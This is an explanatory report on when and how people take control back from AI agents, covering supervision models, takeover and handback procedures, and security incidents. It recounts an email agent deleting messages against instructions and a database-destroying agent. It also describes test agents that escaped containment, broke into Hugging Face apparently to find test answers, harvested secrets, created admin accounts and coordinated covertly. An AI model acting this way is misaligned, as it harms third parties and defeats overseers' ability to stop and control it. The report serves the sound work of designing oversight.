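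A person can also use the model to decide when to return work to the agent. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated runs, the person checks less as time passes without an error and becomes more likely to hand work back. The person may have a reason to stay in control even after repairing the damage, because the risk of further errors takes time to fade. A higher switching fee favours staying with whoever is in control. When Yan and colleagues raised the fee from half to twice its baseline, the share of time under human control rose from 58% to 82% in projects that began with the person in control and fell slightly in those that began with the agent in control.

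These control results are entirely synthetic. The simulation assumes that checking weakens the link between errors, so it can't show that checking does so in practice. The percentages also depend on invented costs, so 46.4% isn't suitable as a staffing target.

Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees every relevant error as soon as it happens. They note that delays could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. Their model doesn't cover emergencies that need an immediate stop, such as an agent deleting a database, because the program controls only how likely a switch is at each moment. Even at the most urgent setting, a switch takes a quarter of a time unit on average, in a project that lasts eight units.

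### What a little human help achieves

A person can do one difficult step and let the agent continue, instead of taking over the whole job. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 27 web tasks. The agent showed each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carried it out unless the person objected. The person could also pause the agent, do some steps and let it resume.

| | Tasks completed | Human steps per task | Gain per human step |
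|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GPT-4o) | 48% | 0 | – |
| Agent with human help (GPT-4o) | 95% | 1.14 | 41 points |
| Agent alone (Llama 3.1 8B) | 4% | 0 | – |
| Agent with human help (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81% | 4.15 | 19 points |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 9 points |

With the stronger model, each human step added 41 percentage points to the success rate, more than four times the gain per step when a person did everything. People typically stepped in when the agent was repeating an invalid action or had clearly chosen the wrong item, such as "Customers" instead of "Orders" when looking for an order. The agent took the final step in 52% of tasks, so a person finished many of the other successful tasks.

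The reported gain is probably too high. The three people who helped the agent co-wrote the paper and knew the system well. With only 27 tasks, the difference between 95% and 89% is less than two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a person and an agent do better than a person alone. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a person can add less to a newer agent that succeeds more often.

Counting human steps also leaves out the time spent watching. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people use the same system to complete ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice. A standard task took 117 seconds on average, and the person acted for only 24 of them. At $80 an hour, 24 seconds cost $0.53 and 117 seconds cost $2.60, so if the person has to watch throughout, the labour costs nearly five times as much as the acting time alone.

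An agent that asks for help only when needed could save much of that time. *Magentic-UI* reports a test of this on 162 tasks, again with GPT-4o. A second language model, which had notes on how to solve each task, played the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with this simulated user, even though it asked for help in only 10% of them.

But the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and, in 18% of the tasks, supplied the final answer because the agent hadn't given one. Per 100 tasks, it answered about 11 requests for help and supplied 18 final answers, and about 22 more tasks succeeded. That is roughly three-quarters of an extra success per contribution, not counting the comments on plans. Many of the extra successes may have come from the simulated user solving the task itself, though. When a more capable model without notes played the user, the success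 rate was 42.6%. Neither figure shows what a real person would add, since no people took part in this test.

Predicting when a person will want to step in is also hard. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* describes models trained to predict this from the agent's proposed action and the steps before it. People intervened at about one step in seven. The best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, but always predicting no intervention would have scored the same. Unlike that rule, the model did identify some interventions.

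The researchers then used such predictions to decide when the agent should ask for help. Sixteen people rated the resulting system 36.8% higher on average than people had rated the original. These ratings measured opinions, such as whether people felt in control and thought they had finished faster, so they don't show that people completed more tasks.

Some people intervened early and soon returned control, others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves, and some never intervened. A company that leaves the decision to each supervisor will therefore get different responses to the same error.

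### An order of responses

A company can reduce these differences by agreeing on an order of responses in advance:

1. **Stop the action if the error could become permanent before a person can respond.** The agent's record of correcting itself doesn't matter here. If stopping would leave the work in an unsafe state, somebody has to take over at once.
2. **If the error is reversible, give the agent a few steps to correct it.** Three is a reasonable starting point, given the medians of two and three steps, but the company should adjust it using its own logs. It should also set the latest time at which a person can still prevent the loss.
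3. **Check the work if the error is still open after those steps, or if a second one appears.** The person should compare the agent's beliefs with the original records and look at everything it has done since the first error.
4. **Correct a single wrong fact or decision and let the agent continue.** This makes sense only if a pilot has shown that the agent works better after such corrections.
5. **Take over if the correction fails, if errors keep appearing, or if nobody can tell how far the damage has spread.** The expected loss should still justify the cost.
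6. **Keep checking for a while after the repair.** The company can use its logs to see how long the risk of another error stays high.

Suppose that at 10:00 the payments agent copies the account number of the wrong supplier, one with a similar name, and an automatic check flags the mismatch two minutes later. The payment won't leave until 11:00 and a person needs 15 minutes to cancel it, so the agent can have three more steps. It wrongly reports that the supplier's record is out of date and resubmits the payment to the same wrong account. The agent has now made another error and used both of its permitted attempts, so a person takes over the payment, which costs $20 for 15 minutes' work. The person also checks the other repairs still in the queue for the same mistake.

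## Taking control and handing the task back

A person who decides to take over from an agent still has to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway, and her repeated commands to stop had no effect. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Wang and colleagues report that she had to end the process directly there.

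For weeks before this, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier parts of a long session to make room for new material. A larger inbox gives the agent more to condense, so the test inbox may never have exposed the problem. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them.

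### When a stop fails

Wang and colleagues count Yue's case among 42 in which somebody recognised a problem and tried to stop the system or transfer the task, but didn't regain control. Their 695 incidents also include 60 in which people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. An incident can belong to both groups, so adding the two numbers could count some cases twice.

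In 54 of the 60 cases where people had no timely chance to intervene, the agent was working largely alone. The same was true of only 17 of the 42 cases where a stop or transfer failed. The other 25 include chatbots such as Replika, an AI companion that kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. Only the 17 resemble what a company would face when taking over from an agent.

These counts cover only reported cases, so they don't show how often stops fail in use. Seventeen failures would be 1.7% of 1,000 attempts to stop such agents, but 0.0017% of a million attempts. Wang and colleagues caution that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and incidents that English-language journalists covered. They also screened 280 of the 2,775 incidents they hadn't selected and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that they missed roughly 230 in the two repositories.

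In these incidents, people generally got control back from outside the channel they used to instruct the system. Yue went to her computer. A German man couldn't use his phone to stop his Alexa speaker playing music at full volume at 2 a.m., and the noise ended when police entered his flat and unplugged it. A company therefore needs a stop that doesn't depend on the agent reading and obeying a message, such as a switch that ends the process or cuts its connection. Somebody should test it while the agent is busy, from where the person on duty will be.

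### The takeover step by step

| Step | Usual failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new actions | The stop is only a message to the agent | The log shows new actions after the stop |
| 2. Revoke access | A forgotten token or scheduled job still works | A request under the agent's name succeeds |
| 3. Bring half-finished work to a safe state | One half of a two-part change stays in place | Two systems disagree about the same item |
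| 4. Establish what the agent did | The person relies on the agent's summary | The summary and the records give different totals |
| 5. Act | The person corrects too quickly, or only the error they noticed | Corrections need further corrections |
| 6. Record | Somebody writes the record later, from memory | The record has conclusions but few times |

The payments example illustrates these steps (all figures are invented). At 10:30, while checking the agent's other repairs, the person who took over one misdirected payment finds a second payment to the wrong supplier. The agent has repaired 30 payments since 9:00. Ten have gone out, and 20 are still in their 60-minute wait. The person decides to take over all the repairs.

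Stopping the agent won't stop those 20 payments, because each one goes out automatically when its hour is up. The person has to hold the queue as well. Pending work is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues report that when an attacker reached the dashboard of an AI trading agent, nobody saw the queued instructions until cryptocurrency worth about $106,200 had left the wallet. Repeated actions can also do damage while people struggle to stop them. An Australian telecommunications firm's software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and stopping it later couldn't undo those trips.

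The person then makes sure they have a working login of their own and revokes every credential the agent could use. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a token that was issued for managing internet domains but could also destroy production data. The person shouldn't ask the agent what it can reach, because its answer may be wrong. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. It is safer to try the old credentials on a harmless request and confirm that the system rejects it.

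In one half-finished repair, the agent has changed the account number but hasn't resubmitted the payment. The person restores the original number and leaves the payment marked as rejected, so the supplier waits a little longer but no money can go to the wrong account. If revoking access would interrupt a step partway through, it may be better to let the step finish first, provided it can't cause the loss the person is trying to prevent.

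A safe state gives the person time to think. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) advised shutting down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. People can shut a process down by hand only if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process. Her argument also applies to an AI agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

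With the queue on hold, the person can establish what the agent did. They should start from the last point at which somebody verified the work, because the agent may have made errors before the first one they noticed. Here that means comparing all 30 repairs with the suppliers' records, which takes an hour at two minutes each and costs $80. The agent's own account can suggest where to look, but it isn't evidence. The PocketOS agent later admitted, "I violated every principle I was given", but that didn't identify what was missing. The person also needs logs that the agent can't alter.

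In the comparison, the person finds a third wrong payment, which went out at 10:10. They cancel the second payment, ask the bank to recall the third, and correct both by hand. Some damage can't be undone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system and couldn't restore that member's place. In a case like this, acting means telling the gym and the affected member, who may never have heard of the agent.

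### Why the person starts at a disadvantage

People are often slower and clumsier just after a takeover than if they had been doing the work all along. Bainbridge gave two main reasons. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves people with an arbitrary collection of harder tasks. Automation also takes away the everyday practice that would have prepared people for those tasks.

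Physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent months watching the automation may perform like an inexperienced operator, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they have misjudged a control. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn it properly only by seeing the results of their decisions. But a takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

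The same could happen with payments. Before the company used an agent, its staff repaired 200 rejected payments a day and knew which suppliers had similar names. Now they see only unknown codes, unusually large payments and letters about changed accounts. They may manage well for a year or two on what they already know, but new staff won't have had that practice. Bainbridge foresaw this problem in plants whose operators had once run them by hand.

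Automation can also hide a problem until it is too large for a person to handle. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so nothing looks unusual until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that keeps trying account numbers until the bank accepts one hides the problem, because its list of completed repairs looks normal.

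She recommended practice and training. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. They should also learn general problem-solving strategies, since they can't rehearse unforeseen faults. Written procedures can't cover everything either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely need to step in. A company could keep some routine payments for its staff each week, though it should count the expense as part of the cost of running the agent.

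### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Bainbridge argued largely from experience and a handful of earlier studies. Researchers have since tested part of her argument in experiments that compare different degrees of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known result, which some of them reported in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better while the automation worked. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to do worse if more of it had been automated. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

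Nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. More automation went with worse performance in five of them, and the average rank correlation was −0.34, where −1 would mean that more automation always went with worse performance. The correlation appeared much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments where the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. AI agents also select actions, so this figure would be more worrying for people who run them, but it seems to rest on only two experiments.

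It is also doubtful how far the result applies to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Only one of the other four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, and reported finding no trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens and colleagues reply that this study wasn't a proper test of the effect.

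Both sides may be right about different people. Reactor operators train regularly for failures, whereas students in these experiments may have had only a few hours with the task. An accountant who takes over from a payments agent probably falls somewhere in between, and may become more like the students after years without practice. That is a guess, since neither side studied office work. The simulator study does not show that experienced staff need no practice, nor does the meta-analysis show that partial automation is always safer.

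### How long it takes to regain control

The most precise measurements of takeovers come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a driving simulator while the automation drove. When a warning sounded or a hazard appeared, researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. Across 520 average times, the mean was 2.72 seconds and the range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

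Part of that range reflects how much of a hurry people were in. The slowest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown. Other differences say more about readiness:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert and not doing another task | 1.19 seconds slower |
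| Sound instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds slower |

The figures for closed eyes and for warnings with sound each rest on five or fewer studies. The drivers who had more time weren't necessarily doing worse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers with little time tend to take over quickly but poorly, and overreact. More time makes takeovers steadier up to a point. Beyond that, it adds little safety, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

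Liang and colleagues found no agreement on a takeover time that applies to every situation. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the mean from the earlier meta-analysis, in which only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could be much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, but not how well.

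The takeover times from these driving studies don't apply to office work. A driver mainly needs to know what is on the road now, and the studies measure the time until the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal. The office equivalent would be the first click after a takeover, which is almost no indication of whether the person understands the job. Somebody who takes over a set of payments needs to know what the agent has already changed, what assumptions it was working from and what is still waiting. Unlike a driver, though, an office worker can often put the work in a safe state and read for an hour.

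The closest figure for how long it takes to rebuild that kind of understanding comes from Bainbridge, who noted that plant operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. She explained that operators keep predictions and decisions about the process in their heads, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, so someone who has to act at once has very little information to act on. Her figure describes a habit of people who expected to take over, not a measured resumption time. None of these studies timed a person taking over a half-finished office task from an AI agent, so a company has to measure this itself.

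Even half an hour can change which takeovers are worthwhile. In the earlier example, repairing a $3,200 payment by hand cost $20, and the takeover threshold was about 1.1%. If the person first needs 30 minutes to understand the situation, at $80 an hour, the cost rises to $60:

0.5% + 60/3,200 ≈ 2.4%

The agent's estimated error rate on branch codes was 1.6%, so taking over those repairs one at a time would no longer be worth the money. If the person takes over ten at once and spends the half hour only once, each repair costs $24 and the threshold falls to about 1.25%. The company should therefore batch such repairs when they can wait.

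Liang and colleagues propose a measure, the takeover buffer, that also works for office tasks. It is the time available minus the time the person needs, so a negative buffer means the person will be too late. Suppose a company holds payments for 60 minutes before sending them and runs ten takeover drills (invented figures). Nine people need 20 minutes to find and cancel a wrong payment, and one needs 70. The average of 25 minutes seems comfortable, but the slowest person had a buffer of −10 minutes, and the money would have gone. The company should make the wait long enough for the slow cases, or speed those cases up with better records and more practice.

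### What the handover record must contain

The person who takes over should start the record when the takeover starts and add to it at each step. The record lets a second person continue if the first has to leave, and it is later the main evidence on whether the agent can have the task back. A company can record five things that Wang and colleagues note are needed to understand a failure but missing from public incident databases: how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm.

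| What to record | In the payments example |
|---|---|
| Who took over, when and on which trigger | Payments supervisor, 10:30, second wrong account number |
| The agent's task, version, autonomy and limits | Account-number repairs without approval, up to $5,000 each |
| The last verified state | 9:00, when all earlier repairs matched the suppliers' records |
| Actions since the last human input | 30 repairs and one unfinished edit |
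| What is finished, unfinished and waiting | 10 payments sent, 20 on hold, one back to rejected |
| Access revoked, and how somebody confirmed it | Login disabled at 10:33; a test request failed |
| Safeguards present, and what they did | The account check skipped payments under $1,000, including the second and third wrong ones |
| What people can still undo, and until when | The second payment cancelled; a recall requested for the third |
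| Who is affected | Two unpaid suppliers and one that received money by mistake |
| What the person did, and what remains open | Three repairs by hand; bank's reply due by 16:00 |
| The suspected cause, and the evidence for it | The agent searched by supplier name and took the first result |

The record should keep observations apart from explanations. The bank's records show that the payment went to the wrong account, but the claim that the agent confused two names is a theory until somebody tests it. Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are, so a long form won't guarantee a good record. It may be better to ask for a few comparisons, such as the number of payments in the agent's log against the number at the bank.

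### When the agent can have the task back

When the damage is under control, the fault that led to the takeover is usually still there, but the company is under pressure to restart the agent because the person's time is expensive and other work is waiting. The company should meet four conditions before handing the task back.

1. **Somebody has found the cause.** They should be able to reproduce the failure in a test environment and make it disappear by changing one thing. Here, they give a copy of the agent the three payments it got wrong and see it choose the wrong supplier again. Then they make it search by supplier number instead of name. If the failure doesn't recur in the copy, it may depend on something that the copy lacks, such as a long session.

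2. **The company has revised the limits.** Repairing the agent isn't enough, because the repair may not work in every case. The company extends the account check to payments under $1,000 and requires approval whenever two suppliers have similar names. A firmer instruction would be a weak substitute. As Wang and colleagues put it, a prohibition typed into a prompt is "a request the agent weighs against others". In Yue's case, the stronger remedy would be to withhold permission to delete, so that losing the instruction again would do no harm.

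3. **The agent has completed a trial with a person watching.** The trial should use the real work in its real volume, since weeks of success with a small inbox didn't prepare OpenClaw for a large one. The person approves each repair after comparing it with the supplier's record. Just watching the screen isn't enough, given how many dangerous commands people approved in the tests described earlier.

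4. **There are enough clean cases to support the failure rate that the company claims.** By the 3/n rule, a claim of less than 1% needs about 300 independent cases without a failure, all of them from after the repair. At three minutes per approval, 300 cases take 15 hours and cost $1,200.

The clean cases must include the situation that caused the failure. Suppose only 2% of payments involve suppliers with similar names. A trial of 300 payments would then contain about six of them, and six clean cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% on such payments. The company could build more test cases from old payments. Otherwise it should keep requiring approval for payments involving similar names, even after it hands the rest of the work back to the agent.

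A trial that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing a 300-case trial. If the company decides beforehand to run 474 cases and allow one failure, the trial supports the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and this agent would pass about 75% of the time. The longer trial costs about $1,900. The company mustn't run 300 cases, see a failure and only then decide that one is acceptable.

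The company can hand the task back in stages. If the supplier search isn't used to repair missing references, the agent can resume that work first while people continue to repair account numbers. If nobody can find the cause, the company should treat the affected type of work as outside the design envelope and leave it with people.

The handback can go wrong in the same ways as the handover. The agent's notes from the morning still list payments the person has since repaired, so an agent that resumes from them might pay a supplier twice. The agent should start a new run from the current records, with new credentials and the revised limits. The person should finish or release every payment they have open before the agent starts, and write down the time control passes. If two logins edit the same payment after that time, the handback has failed and someone needs to hold the queue again.

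## Taking over during a security incident

During a security incident, the biggest drawback of a takeover is often the time it needs. A company can hold a suspicious payment for an hour while somebody decides what to do, but an intruder who has reached one computer won't wait. The need for speed can be a reason for or against a takeover, depending on what the agent is doing. If the agent is defending the company, making it wait for a person may let the intruder reach more computers, but if the agent has itself broken into something, every minute before somebody stops it can add to the damage.

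### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the period between getting into one system and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. It reported that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and the intrusions it sees may not be typical.

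Defenders long aimed for the "1-10-60" rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to fix it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls the rule obsolete now that the average breakout takes less than half an hour. Sixty minutes was already too slow for the average intrusion in 2024. Analysts may also take much longer than the ten-minute target to investigate. A company should time its own people from the alert to the decision, including the time it takes to wake somebody at night.

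The average intruder moves on after 29 minutes, so a person who needs 20 minutes to respond can finish in time if the alert goes out at once, but not if it goes out ten minutes late. Nobody can respond in time to an intruder who needs only 27 seconds. Participants at a workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that both automated attacks and agent failures may happen too fast for human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

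### An agent about to isolate a server

Suppose an agent that guards a company's network is about to isolate a server, cutting it off from the other machines. The agent has found signs of an attack but could be mistaken. Isolating a healthy server costs $50,000 in lost business, and if the attack is real, each minute of delay costs $2,000. A person who takes over needs 20 minutes to decide and still has a 3% chance of causing the $50,000 loss. These figures are invented.

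The takeover rule needs one change here, because the delay is expensive only if the attack is real. With a wrong isolation as the loss, q, L and h mean the same as before. Let d be the cost of a minute's delay and t the length of the takeover in minutes. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is qL. If a person takes over, it is hL, plus dt whenever the attack is real. Taking over is cheaper when

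qL > hL + (1 − q)dt

Collecting the terms in q gives

q > (hL + dt) / (L + dt)

For a 20-minute takeover, dt is $40,000 and the threshold is 41,500/90,000, or about 46%. For a two-minute takeover, the threshold is 5,500/54,000, or about 10%. The formula leaves out the person's labour because 20 minutes at $80 an hour costs only $27.

If the chance of a wrong isolation is 30%, letting the agent act costs $15,000 on average, compared with $29,500 for a 20-minute takeover and $4,300 for a two-minute one. For a person with the same judgement, whether taking over saves money therefore depends on how quickly they can decide.

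The answer changes again if somebody can undo a wrong isolation for $2,000:

| Length of takeover | Threshold if a wrong isolation costs $50,000 | Threshold if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10% | 68% |
| 5 minutes | 19% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | 31% | 91% |
| 20 minutes | 46% | 95% |
| 60 minutes | 71% | 98% |

When reversal is cheap and a takeover takes 20 minutes, the agent should nearly always isolate the server first and let a person review the decision afterwards. But the review has to come soon. If the $50,000 is the cost of keeping the server offline for five hours, at $10,000 an hour, then somebody has to reconnect it within 12 minutes to keep the loss to $2,000. A company that lets the agent act first therefore still needs a person on standby, though the agent no longer has to wait for that person before isolating the server.

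An agent that acts on ordinary alarms can be wrong often enough to exceed even the thresholds near 95%. In the earlier example of an automatic check, only one alarm in 57 was real, so an agent that isolated a server after every such alarm would be wrong 98% of the time. Over 57 alarms, its 56 needless isolations would cost $112,000. Having a person spend 20 minutes on each alarm before acting would cost about $43,000, nearly all of it from the delay in the one real attack. The agent should therefore gather more evidence before it isolates anything, and its authority to act alone should depend on how often it has been right with similar evidence.

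The formula also leaves out the chance that the person wrongly clears a real attack. If that happens 3% of the time and the attack then runs for another hour, the threshold rises from 46% to 48% for a 20-minute takeover and from 10% to 16% for a two-minute one, since being quick helps less if the person sometimes lets the intruder stay.

In a real incident, damage doesn't grow at a constant rate. An intruder may do little harm on the first machine and a great deal after reaching a second one that holds customer records. The person then needs to decide before the intruder reaches the second machine, and the company should count the time from when the intruder got in, as far as it can tell.

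Nobody can work all this out while an attack is under way. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies in slides for the NIST workshop to build a containment decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without breaking live services and what doing nothing would cost. Those are L and d in the formula. A company could estimate both for each type of machine, and would probably find that an agent may isolate an employee's laptop on modest evidence but needs approval to isolate the database behind its shop.

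An attacker who knows what the agent reacts to could also fake signs of attacks on healthy servers, so that the agent isolates them and shuts down the company's business. CrowdStrike reports that attackers have already fed malicious prompts to AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The design envelope should therefore limit how many servers the agent may isolate in an hour, with a trigger that calls a person when the agent reaches the limit. A real attack on many servers would also reach the limit, and a person should take over then too.

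### When the agent causes the incident

At its workshop in May 2026, NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that results from their use or failure. In July, OpenAI had an incident of the latter kind. Its models were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards shows when people at the company noticed something and what they did about it:

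| Date (2026) | What people did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the run can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes the tests. |
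| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the incident has affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert goes out at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the test runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials its responders have found, and the two companies discover the connection. OpenAI blocks the test completely. |
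| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, including a version it had overlooked at first. |

The break-in had ended six days before OpenAI's alert went out, so a takeover on 19 July could no longer protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had found the intrusion and replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted them about those credentials.

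Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The decision on 27 June is the easiest to test against the takeover rule. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose pausing the test would have wasted $10,000 of computing (an invented figure). Even if the loss from the incident were only $4 million, the threshold would be 10,000/4,000,000, or 0.25%, so on-call staff should have let the run continue only if they were at least 99.75% sure that the agents wouldn't cause such an incident.

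That calculation is a little unfair to them. The models' task in the test was to break into systems, so activity that looked like an attack may have seemed normal. A pause in June might not have prevented the July break-in, since OpenAI intervened on 5 July and the agents still got out a few days later.

Responders took the right first steps, but OpenAI had the tests running again within two days, after closing only the route the agents had used. The people who approved the restart didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. Responders in June had seen agents in separate runs exchanging messages and helping one another, but the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped this. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages and had reached the internet.

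On 19 July, in the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first stop, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. A test run can be repeated, and the investigation can continue from the logs after the agents have stopped, so a person investigating such an alert doesn't need to understand the activity before interrupting it, though they can easily feel that they should.

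Stopping one agent or one machine wasn't enough. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop raised the same difficulty, noting that cutting off a single machine may not contain an agent because agents can reach many tools and connected services. They also noted that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. So responders need to preserve evidence before they rebuild anything.

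OpenAI also brought in outsiders. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed how the models had behaved. Outsiders can question explanations that staff have grown used to, such as that strange activity is just part of the test. But they are too slow to take over from an agent, so they can help only with the investigation and the decision to restart.

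### Pauses, restarts and a stop that failed

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Right after the incident, it had also halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided for each type of work whether that work could resume.

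OpenAI also announced a new rule that its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

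Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody shows that it's safe, whereas the run in June continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If the alert on 19 July had counted as critical, responders would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents got hold of the 956 secrets.

Still, the two half-hours add up to an hour between the first worrying sign and the pause. The average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second machine in less than half that time. An hour may be acceptable for agents in a well-isolated environment with nothing valuable in reach, but it would be too long for an agent with access to live customer data.

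OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The new procedure failed within a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the failure to 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

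The monitoring system caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic stop would work, or that a run still going must have been allowed to continue. In either case, acknowledging the alert did not show who was in control. An alert screen could avoid this by removing the "acknowledge" button and requiring the reviewer to stop the run, declare the alarm false or name the person who will decide.

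OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian wire report, connects the pause with agents that had exceeded their instructions on American government websites, and TechSpot with the escape on 20 September. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI had a better basis for this restart than for the one in July, because it looked for new ways out as well as closing the old one. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses, including one that agents could have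 used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

In November OpenAI introduced a central stop for its research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has its own number, which the software running the model checks with a central service before producing output. To stop a job, a monitoring system tells the service to refuse that job's requests. This stop doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction, as Summer Yue's failed messages to her email agent did. If the central service fails, every job is blocked.

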